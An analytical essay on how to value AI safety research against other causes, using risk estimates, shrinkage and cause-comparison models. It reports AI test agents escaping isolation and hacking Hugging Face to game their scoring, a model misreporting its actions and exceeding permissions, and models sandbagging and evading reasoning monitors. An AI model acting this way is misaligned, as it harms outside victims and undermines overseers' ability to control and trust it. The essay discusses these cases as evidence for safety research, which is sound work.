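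Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and she compares those that aren't to religious arguments. Researchers can't test the final claim that AI will kill everyone, but they can test some of the claims leading to it, such as whether AI systems deceive their developers or escape from a closed test. Aviation engineers also estimate the risk of disasters they have never seen, by combining the probabilities of smaller failures. However, they can measure how often each part fails, whereas Ord had to estimate by judgement both of the probabilities he multiplied to get 10 per cent.

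Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against banning something than against funding research. They are mainly concerned with policies that restrict people's freedom, such as preventing companies from releasing models openly, because governments must justify such restrictions to their citizens. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation doesn't need public consent to pay for research, so the objection about legitimacy doesn't apply to it, but the estimates are just as unreliable when a foundation uses them. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help even if the AI risk were negligible. Some AI safety research would too, such as work on keeping today's AI agents out of other companies' computers. One reader replied that governments should also check that their policies would still be good if the risk were high.

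### The number behind a budget

A funder who declines to state a probability of AI catastrophe still has to choose a budget, and any budget makes sense only for some probabilities. A commenter on the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's blog proposes that analysts first work out how high the risk would have to be to change their decision, and then ask only whether it is above or below that level.

By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, $10 billion of AI safety research is worth funding if it lowers the risk over a decade by at least about 1 in 65,000. A government that expects the research to remove 1 per cent of the risk should therefore fund it if the risk is above roughly 0.15 per cent a decade. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament experts' estimate of 3 per cent is about 0.4 per cent a decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is about 0.05 per cent a decade. The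 experts' estimate therefore justifies the spending, but the superforecasters' estimate does so only if the research would remove at least 3 per cent of the risk, or if catastrophes that fall short of extinction are also counted.

This reply is weaker than its supporters sometimes claim. A government that spends nothing may think the risk is tiny, or it may think the research would fail. The budget depends on the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it the money would remove, so nobody can work out the government's view of the risk from the budget alone.

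### Managers and engineers at NASA

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, asked three NASA engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of the main engines. The engineers put it at about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, but said 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him.

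Feynman found the same gap in estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle for any reason. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 on a given flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two Shuttles. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights was 39 per cent at the engineers' rate and about one in a million at the managers' rate.

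Supporters of AI safety research can point out that the low estimate of the Shuttle's risk came from people with a reason to keep launching, and that AI companies have a similar reason to keep releasing models. But the engineers were more pessimistic because they had better evidence and, although the Shuttle was new, a reference class in earlier rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. The Shuttle's designers could hope to do several times better than that, but not thousands of times better.

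### Colliders and flawed arguments

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State switched on its heavy-ion collider in 2000, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. One worry was that collisions might create a form of matter that converted everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists had no past failures from which to estimate the risk, but they replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One group used evidence of this kind to calculate that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million.

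The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that this limit was less reassuring than it sounded. With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million amounts to 120 expected deaths. Another group's most cautious limit amounted to 60,000 expected deaths. That group also had theoretical reasons to think a disaster was impossible, so Kent was criticizing the limits, not estimating the true risk.

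Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg identified a more general problem in their paper *Probing the Improbable*. When physicists calculate that a risk is one in a billion, the result holds only if their argument is sound. The overall probability of a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose an argument implies a risk of 1 in 1 billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 10 million to the total risk, which is a hundred times the calculated risk. Ord and his colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers to argue that 1 in 1,000 is not too high an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw.

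The argument about cosmic rays had a gap. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Earth or the Moon, whereas a collider might create one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, physicists therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole but have survived. Experts can also be wrong about physics they think they understand. American scientists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

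For AI, this reasoning rules out extremely low estimates more clearly than it supports high ones. Suppose a critic has an argument that the risk is below one in a million, but accepts a 1 in 10 chance that the argument is wrong and a 1 per cent risk if it is. The critic's overall estimate should be about 1 in 1,000. The formula also lowers high estimates. If someone gives an argument for a 90 per cent risk an even chance of being sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 2 per cent, their overall estimate should be 46 per cent.

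For both physicists and AI researchers, the result depends on what people would believe if the argument failed. Physicists could judge that partly from the survival of stars, but AI researchers have to rely on the kind of judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. Anyone who uses shrinkage, which moves unreliable estimates towards prior expectations, has to rely on it too.

### The break-ins of 2026

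In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test so that they could outwit it.

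The OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the attack, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's August 2026 report says that on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the company found that its own agents were probably responsible.

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, also mentions intrusions by agents from Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that were set up wrongly. In October it disclosed further incidents involving government websites.

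These events are good evidence about oversight because they show that agents can cooperate on a large scale in ways nobody requested, that isolation can fail, and that a leading developer may learn of the failure only after the victim does. The break-ins happened during tests, but the computers belonged to real companies that had not agreed to take part. Before 2026, a sceptic could say that AI systems behaved like this only in experiments designed to provoke it.

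How much the break-ins should change an estimate of extinction risk depends on how likely they would be if AI were never going to cause a catastrophe. Suppose they are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Someone who had put the risk at 3 per cent should then raise it to almost 6 per cent, and someone who had put it at 0.38 per cent should raise it to about 0.76 per cent. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of almost eight. Someone who thinks careless security would produce such incidents in either kind of world should hardly change their estimate.

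Astronomers can use small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen because they know how frequency changes with size. Nobody knows how the number of break-ins by AI agents relates to the chance of human extinction. That number also includes only incidents that somebody noticed and disclosed, and it will rise as companies run more agents, even if each agent becomes safer.

Many steps separate breaking into a company's computers from killing everyone. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that a much more capable AI system could trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a biologist and computer scientist, thinks an attempt to make one would probably fail, because the pieces have to come together in the right order at the right temperature, and one misplaced piece can ruin the virus. The agents that attacked Hugging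 Face provide some evidence about whether AI systems would try to evade human control, but almost none about whether AI systems could make a virus.

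## Comparing a measured return with a guessed one

A funder who regards the probability of an AI catastrophe as a guess may still have to compare AI safety research with programmes that have measured returns. One way is to express both returns as benefit per dollar. But if an analyst estimates a return of 1,000 for one programme from a chain of guesses and a return of 10 for another from accident records, the first is not necessarily a hundred times better, because its estimate is much more likely to be wrong. Statisticians correct for this by considering how large an estimate's error is likely to be and what return they would have expected before they saw it.

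### The optimizer's curse

Suppose three programmes all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because a programme is more likely to come top when its value is overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, used this example to show that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased.

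The disappointment grows with the number of options. With 30 equally good ones, it is about twice the standard deviation of the errors, according to Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when some options really are better than others. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler first reported an average disappointment of 0.22, then corrected it to 0.54 in 2007. If the values are three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07.

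Rough estimates make the problem much worse. Suppose a funder compares three equally good AI safety programmes, using estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of a factor of 100. The programme with the highest estimate will typically look about 50 times better than it is. If the funder compares three equally good building programmes and the standard deviation is a factor of 1.6, the programme with the highest estimate will typically look about 1.5 times better than it is.

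When a funder ranks some programmes on good evidence and others on bad evidence, one with bad evidence tends to come first. Suppose ten programmes are equally good, and the funder knows the exact return on one but has rough estimates for the other nine. If each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low, at least one of the nine will look better than the known programme 511 times out of 512.

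Donors who never write down a number have the same problem. *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that their informal thinking also involves uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option. Critics of AI safety research can therefore argue that many of its donors chose it from a long list of causes because its estimated value was enormous, and that the estimate is probably too high. But an overrated programme can still be the best one on the list, and if all the estimates were equally unreliable, correcting them in the same way would leave their order unchanged.

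### Shrinkage

Shrinkage means moving an estimate towards what was expected beforehand, further the less reliable the estimate is. Holden Karnofsky applied it to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more, although its average is lower.

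A beer-rating website he cites handles this by giving every beer the equivalent of ten reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. A beer with three 5-star reviews gets about 4.0, while one with a hundred gets 4.9.

Charities do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a more general formula. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If both the prior expectation and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions, then

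adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ σₚ² + estimate ÷ σₑ²) ÷ (1 ÷ σₚ² + 1 ÷ σₑ²)

where σₚ is the standard deviation of the prior and σₑ that of the error. In Karnofsky's example, the prior is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates a value of 10. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted estimate is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, it is only 0.1.

Karnofsky used this reasoning against people who argue that a project to save humanity must be worth funding even if their analysis is 99.99 per cent likely to be wrong. If the error in such a claim is as large as the claim itself, a larger claim should influence the funder less. A claimed value of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and a claimed value of 1,000 shrinks to 0.001.

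Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates but not with using a normal or log-normal distribution for every case. A normal distribution makes extreme values almost impossible. Under Karnofsky's prior, only about one in 10²³ projects would have a true value of 10, so even decent evidence for one would look like a mistake. If very large values are more common than that, a large estimate should be reduced less.

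Karnofsky doubted that people could usually make the adjustment formally, because they disagree about which past projects belong in the comparison. He preferred to state his intuition openly and look for several unrelated arguments that reach the same conclusion, since their errors partly cancel. AI safety research does poorly on this test. For example, Shulman and Thornley's estimate of its value relies on Ord's probability of a catastrophe. In a follow-up to Karnofsky's argument, GiveWell suggested requiring a minimum estimated return and then using the strength of the evidence to choose among the projects that meet it.

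### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The estimated return is 10 for a measured programme and 1,000 for a speculative one. The funder expects a typical programme to return 1.

The calculation uses logarithms to base 10, so a return of 1 becomes 0, 10 becomes 1 and 1,000 becomes 3. On this scale the prior has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of programmes return between 0.1 and 10. The error has a standard deviation of 0.2 for the measured programme and 2 for the speculative one.

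Because the prior is 0, shrinkage just multiplies each estimate by σₚ² ÷ (σₚ² + σₑ²):

Measured: 1 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.04) = 0.96, a return of about 9

Speculative: 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.6, a return of about 4

These are medians, so the true return is as likely to be above them as below. The means are higher because a return can be thousands above the median but cannot fall below zero. On this scale, the mean equals the median multiplied by e^(2.65s²), where s² is the variance left after shrinkage. That variance is about 0.04 for the measured programme and 0.8 for the speculative one, so the means are about 10 and 33.

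| | Measured programme | Speculative programme |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated return | 10 | 1,000 |
| Median, if the prior's standard deviation is 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Mean, if it is 1 | 10 | 33 |
| Median, if it is 0.5 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Mean, if it is 0.5 | 8 | 3 |

With the wider prior, the measured programme has the higher median, but the speculative one has the higher mean. The speculative programme has only about a 35 per cent chance of doing better than the measured one, and more than two thirds of its mean comes from a 6 per cent chance that it returns over 100. A funder who maximises expected value should still choose the speculative programme, while a funder who wants the programme more likely to do better should choose the measured one.

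With the narrower prior, the measured programme is better on both counts. The two means are equal when the prior's standard deviation is about 0.77, at which point roughly 1 programme in 200 returns more than 100. On expected value, a funder should favour the speculative programme over the measured one only if they think such returns are more common than that.

Analysts sometimes estimate the width of the prior from the options themselves, a method called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did a similar paper published a year later. The costs per year of life saved that Tengs and her colleagues collected ranged from net savings to over $10 billion, which suggests a very wide prior. But some of that variation was error in the estimates, and nobody has a similar list of completed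 programmes for preventing human extinction.

The centre of the prior is just as debatable. In the comments on GiveWell's article, David Barry considered an estimate that one kind of health charity saved a life for $100, and supposed that the estimate came from the best 5 per cent of such charities. A typical one would then save a life for $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for $260 if they differ by a factor of only 10.

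### A return of 3 and a return of 11

In Jones's baseline, the first dollar spent on AI safety returns about $3. The National Institute of Building Sciences reports a return of about $11 for each dollar spent on building codes, but the two ratios are not directly comparable.

| | AI safety | Building codes |
|---|---|---|
| What the money buys | Research and anything else that lowers the risk | Stronger buildings that use known methods |
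| Which dollars | The first | The average of all |
| Who benefits | The whole world, though Jones counts only Americans | Almost entirely people in the United States |
| Evidence for the effect | An assumption | Simulations that use records of hazards and damage |

The 11 is a return on construction, not on research, and the next improvement to a building code will probably save less than the average one did. The ratio for AI safety probably also overstates the return on the next dollar, because other funders spent the first dollar long ago.

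Counting the rest of the world would raise the AI figure. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so if every life has the same value, a return of 3 becomes about 72. Valuing lives in proportion to national income would make the return about 12, because the world economy is roughly four times the size of the American one.

The assumed effect of the spending matters just as much. Jones calculates that if money were one-fifth as effective as in his baseline, the return would fall from 3 to 0.6, and the best budget would be zero. His formula also appears not to charge people for all ten years of spending, and doing so lowers the baseline return to about 0.4. Counting every life in the world equally then raises it to about 10, close to the figure for building codes. That match is a coincidence, since defensible choices put the AI figure anywhere from 0.4 to 72. The figure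 for building codes also falls to about 1 if a funder counts only deaths, injuries and trauma, but it depends much less on guesses about whether the remedy works.

### Paying to find out

Karnofsky also complained that people who take estimates literally have no reason to check them. If they estimate that controlling the weather would do far more good than anything else, an expensive test of whether anyone can control it seems to waste money they could spend on doing so. A fuller calculation gives them a reason to check because it includes the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. This value can be large when the answer might change what the funder does.

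Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder has $100 million. Research in an established field returns $3 per dollar. AI safety research returns $10 per dollar if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and the funder gives it a 20 per cent chance of working. AI safety research then returns $2 per dollar on average, so the funder should choose the established field. But the funder could first spend $5 million on a pilot that reveals whether AI safety research works.

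- **Without the pilot:** the funder spends $100 million on the established field, for a benefit of $300 million.
- **With the pilot:**
  - 20 per cent chance that the research works: the funder spends the remaining $95 million on AI safety, for a benefit of $950 million.
  - 80 per cent chance that it does not: the funder spends the $95 million on the established field, for a benefit of $285 million.

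The average benefit with the pilot is 0.2 × 950 + 0.8 × 285, or $418 million. The pilot therefore adds $118 million, whereas $5 million of ordinary AI safety research would produce only $10 million of benefit on average.

No real pilot would be perfectly reliable. If this one were right 80 per cent of the time, a good result would raise the chance that the research works from 20 to 50 per cent. The funder would then switch to AI safety, and the average benefit would be about $346 million, which is still a gain. If the pilot were right only 60 per cent of the time, a good result would raise the chance to just 27 per cent. The established field would still look better whatever the result, so the information would be worthless.

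A real AI safety pilot might be closer to 60 per cent accurate than to 80. Researchers can test whether a method detects a hidden goal that they planted in a model, but the result is only weak evidence about whether the method would prevent a catastrophe. The pilot is also useless if the danger arrives before the funder can act on the result. But researchers usually publish their results, so a pilot can also influence how other funders spend their money.

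Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes for donors, included this kind of calculation in a model it released in 2023. The model estimates a research project's value from how much spending the project would redirect to something better, allowing for the chance that it finds no improvement or that nobody acts on its findings. It subtracts the good that the research money could have done directly. This part of the model covers only research on global health and animal welfare, but a funder could apply the same reasoning to aviation or AI safety.

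### Models that compare causes

The rest of the 2023 model estimates the years of healthy life that $1,000 buys in health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophe. It draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and repeats the calculation 150,000 times. When Rethink Priorities set no limit on how far into the future the model counted, the average value of preventing existential catastrophe was positive in some sets of 150,000 runs and negative in others, and it settled only after billions of runs. The average depended mainly on how long humanity survives and how fast it spreads through space. The model therefore stops counting after a thousand years by default. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* adds that uncertainty grows with time, so a funder may reasonably give less weight to estimates of more distant effects.

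Laura Duffy (2023), also of Rethink Priorities, counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years and compared malaria nets with twelve imaginary $100 million projects to reduce existential risk. The table shows two of these projects. The reliable one has a 90 per cent chance of affecting the risk and, if it does, a 90 per cent chance of reducing it. The long shot could lower the risk much more, but it has only a 20 per cent chance of affecting it and, if it does, a 45 per cent chance of increasing it. The last two columns give approximate values converted from Duffy's logarithmic scores.

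| Years of healthy life per $1,000, adjusted for attitude to risk | Neutral | Slightly averse to achieving nothing or doing harm | Moderately averse to the worst outcomes for the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Reliable project | 188 | 2 | 25 |
| Long shot | 806 | −500 | 130 |

The long shot comes first in two columns and last in the other. The order can also change with the formula used to model a given attitude. A different formula for a slight aversion to achieving nothing or doing harm gives the reliable project a score of about 32 and the nets about 16.

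The assumptions about the existential-risk projects are also generous. The reliable project lowers the risk by an average of 1.6 in 10,000 for each $1 billion, 16 times Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure for AI spending. With their figure, the project would save about 12 years per $1,000 for a neutral funder, fewer than malaria nets save.

Duffy did not include aviation, but fire extinguishers in aircraft lavatories cost about $35,000 per year of life saved in today's money, or roughly 0.03 years per $1,000. A funder might therefore reduce an estimate for AI safety enough to prefer malaria nets and still find AI safety hundreds of times better than a good aviation measure. In Duffy's model, AI safety would fall below aviation only for a funder who dislikes the chance of doing harm so much that AI safety's score becomes negative.

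In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that uses a newer model to divide donations among charitable funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, including one for AI safety. The model scores each of these funds under several worldviews, which differ in the weight placed on animals, future people and avoiding risk. It then divides an assumed $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score as that fund receives more. The first round distributed more than $700,000 in actual donations.

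Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* acknowledges that reasonable changes to the inputs can shift the result. Small changes in the share of extinction risk attributed to AI, engineered viruses or nuclear war can move a large part of the budget. Some worldviews also give less weight to the top 2.5 per cent of simulated outcomes, a threshold Rethink Priorities describes as a judgement call. In the invented example above, ignoring the top 2.5 per cent altogether would cut the speculative programme's mean from 33 to about 15, which still beats the measured programme. Ignoring the top 10 per cent would put the measured programme ahead.

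Some figures for programmes with visible results are guesses too. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*, a reader asked how the organisation had estimated the number of hens that a dollar helps free from cages. Duffy replied that the available figures were averages for past spending, and that she had reduced one of them by 70 per cent as a rough guess at the effect of the next dollar.

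## Whether more research money makes AI safer

Every estimate of the value of AI safety research contains a guess about how far money lowers the risk. The evidence for that guess has to be indirect, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of an event that has never happened. A grant makes a catastrophe less likely only if researchers find a method that reduces some kind of bad behaviour, the method still works on more capable systems, developers use it, and the behaviour could contribute to a catastrophe. There is now good evidence that researchers can find such methods, but much less for the other three conditions.

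### Methods that reduce a measured failure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran the most systematic recent test through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and reported it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had public tests, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each kind, they set five AI agents to work on a small language model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, saw the model's scores on three to five tests, and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

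The agents reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect ones. In every case, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for a single test, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

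Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. On average, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception over several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent. That comparison is unfair to the researchers because they had at most eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing its result. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so the optimizer's curse inflates it. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal for deception at only 20 per cent.

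Other work suggests that targeted training helps. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into obeying harmful requests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. Simpler remedies are less effective. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that safety instructions in the prompt usually cut the rate of unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10 per cent.

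Companies also report improvements in the models they sell. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its usual safeguards, and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a different simulation. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour it tested for without removing the underlying tendency.

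### When a test changes a decision

A test can also make people safer if its results lead a developer not to release a model. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model did not always accurately report what it had done and tended to exceed its permissions. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

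Tests had already delayed its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger protections. Days before OpenAI announced a further pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

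These decisions delayed products, so they are better evidence than a promise to act. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a decision about public release would not have stopped them. OpenAI also ran these tests itself, and would probably have done so without a donor's help. Outside money adds most when it pays for tests that a company would not run or would not publish.

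### Safety scores and capability

A model may score higher on a safety test only because it has become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked whether models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other.

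| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests they examined correlated closely with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so a safety test whose correlation with capability is 82 per cent is hard to distinguish from a capability test. A grant to raise scores on such a test would add little, because developers will raise them anyway by building better models. Extra money can add more where a safety test's correlation with capability is low or negative.

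Later studies found further problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A model that answers "unsafe" every time scores 2π ÷ (1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so that model scores 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree.

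In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that tests with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. One test of social bias, often the only one that companies report for a new model, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

All this weakens claims that a new model is safer than an old one because it scores higher. It weakens Chen and colleagues' results less, because they compared the same model before and after a short period of training, so greater capability is unlikely to explain the gains. They also required improvement on several tests at once, which is harder to achieve by accident if the tests measure different things.

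Because safety and capability research overlap, safety research may also speed up the development of AI. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies then used it to make chatbots that people would pay for. A grant would make people less safe if it removed 2 per cent of the risk but brought dangerous systems forward by a year, and other researchers would have used that year to remove 3 per cent.

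Ren and colleagues want the designers of every new safety test to report how strongly its scores correlate with capability, which would help funders choose work that does little to speed up AI. Some projects are still hard to judge, such as agents that search for better safety training. These agents could also search for better training of other kinds, and Chen and colleagues warn that capability may improve faster than safety because feedback on capability is easier to obtain.

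### Stronger models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use other AI models to monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this monitoring has become harder with GPT-6 Astra, which controls what it writes better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

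OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text, and it stressed that most of the evidence came from tests in which people had told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also seemed to behave better overall, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if a model reveals less in its reasoning, it could also receive fewer flags because its misbehaviour is harder to detect.

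The same problem could affect studies like the one by Chen and colleagues. Their monitor read the agents' reasoning and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tended to reveal it in their reasoning, but says future models might not.

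Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring "fragile". Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design further. A safety method can therefore stop working because of an engineering decision that the method's inventors had no part in.

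GPT-6.1 Astra is another reason to doubt that improvements last. Mint reports that OpenAI had made the model less inclined to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, and had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose safety training for an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. This closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models scored 156 and 158 on an index of capability, so the result is weak evidence about supervising a system far more capable than its supervisor.

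*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated safety research could fail even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. Much of the research requires judgement that is hard to check. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system.

Supporters can reply that no method has to work for ever. If a method makes one generation of models reliable enough to help test the next, researchers can repeat the process and replace the method when it starts to fail. This plan is reasonable as long as people can tell when the method is failing, so reasoning that people cannot read and errors that they do not notice are more serious setbacks than a poor test score.

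### People and money

More money may also achieve little if the field has too few people to use it. Coefficient Giving reported such a shortage in 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a similar one inside a company in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, writing that they have far fewer researchers than exciting research directions.

Some groups still expect to grow quickly. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, received more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it plans to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers within a year and to train over 20 fellows annually.

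The forum post *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models what would happen if Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation began giving on a large scale in 2028. In the main scenario, $6.84 billion would be available for AI safety that year, 31 times the 2025 level, but the field could use only $0.92 billion of it well, 4.2 times the 2025 level. About $20 billion would be left over between 2028 and 2032, and the field could not use the full amount each year until 2033.

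This scenario rests on assumptions, and recent giving suggests it may be too pessimistic. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, which exceeds the model's limit for 2028. But that sum covers a wider range of work than the model does, and a commitment can be spent over several years.

Automation might ease the shortage. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. The $4 does not cover the computers that train the model or the people who choose the tests and check the results. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that a shortage of ideas does not limit this kind of research. If the shortage is of people who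 can check the work, cheaper agents will help much less.

### How aircraft learned to avoid each other

Aviation research can take decades to save lives. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and the industry began looking for a device to warn pilots of other aircraft. Engineers realised that the warning should depend on time as well as distance. Two aircraft 5 miles apart and flying straight at each other will collide in 30 seconds if they are closing at 600 miles per hour, but in only 15 seconds at 1,200.

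Early collision-warning devices gave too many false alarms in busy airspace. In the 1970s engineers turned to transponders, which airliners already carried to reply to radar on the ground, and in 1981 the FAA chose a system that used them. In 1986, a collision over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killed 82 people. Congress then made the system compulsory, and airlines had to install it in all their larger aircraft by the end of 1993, 37 years after the Grand Canyon collision.

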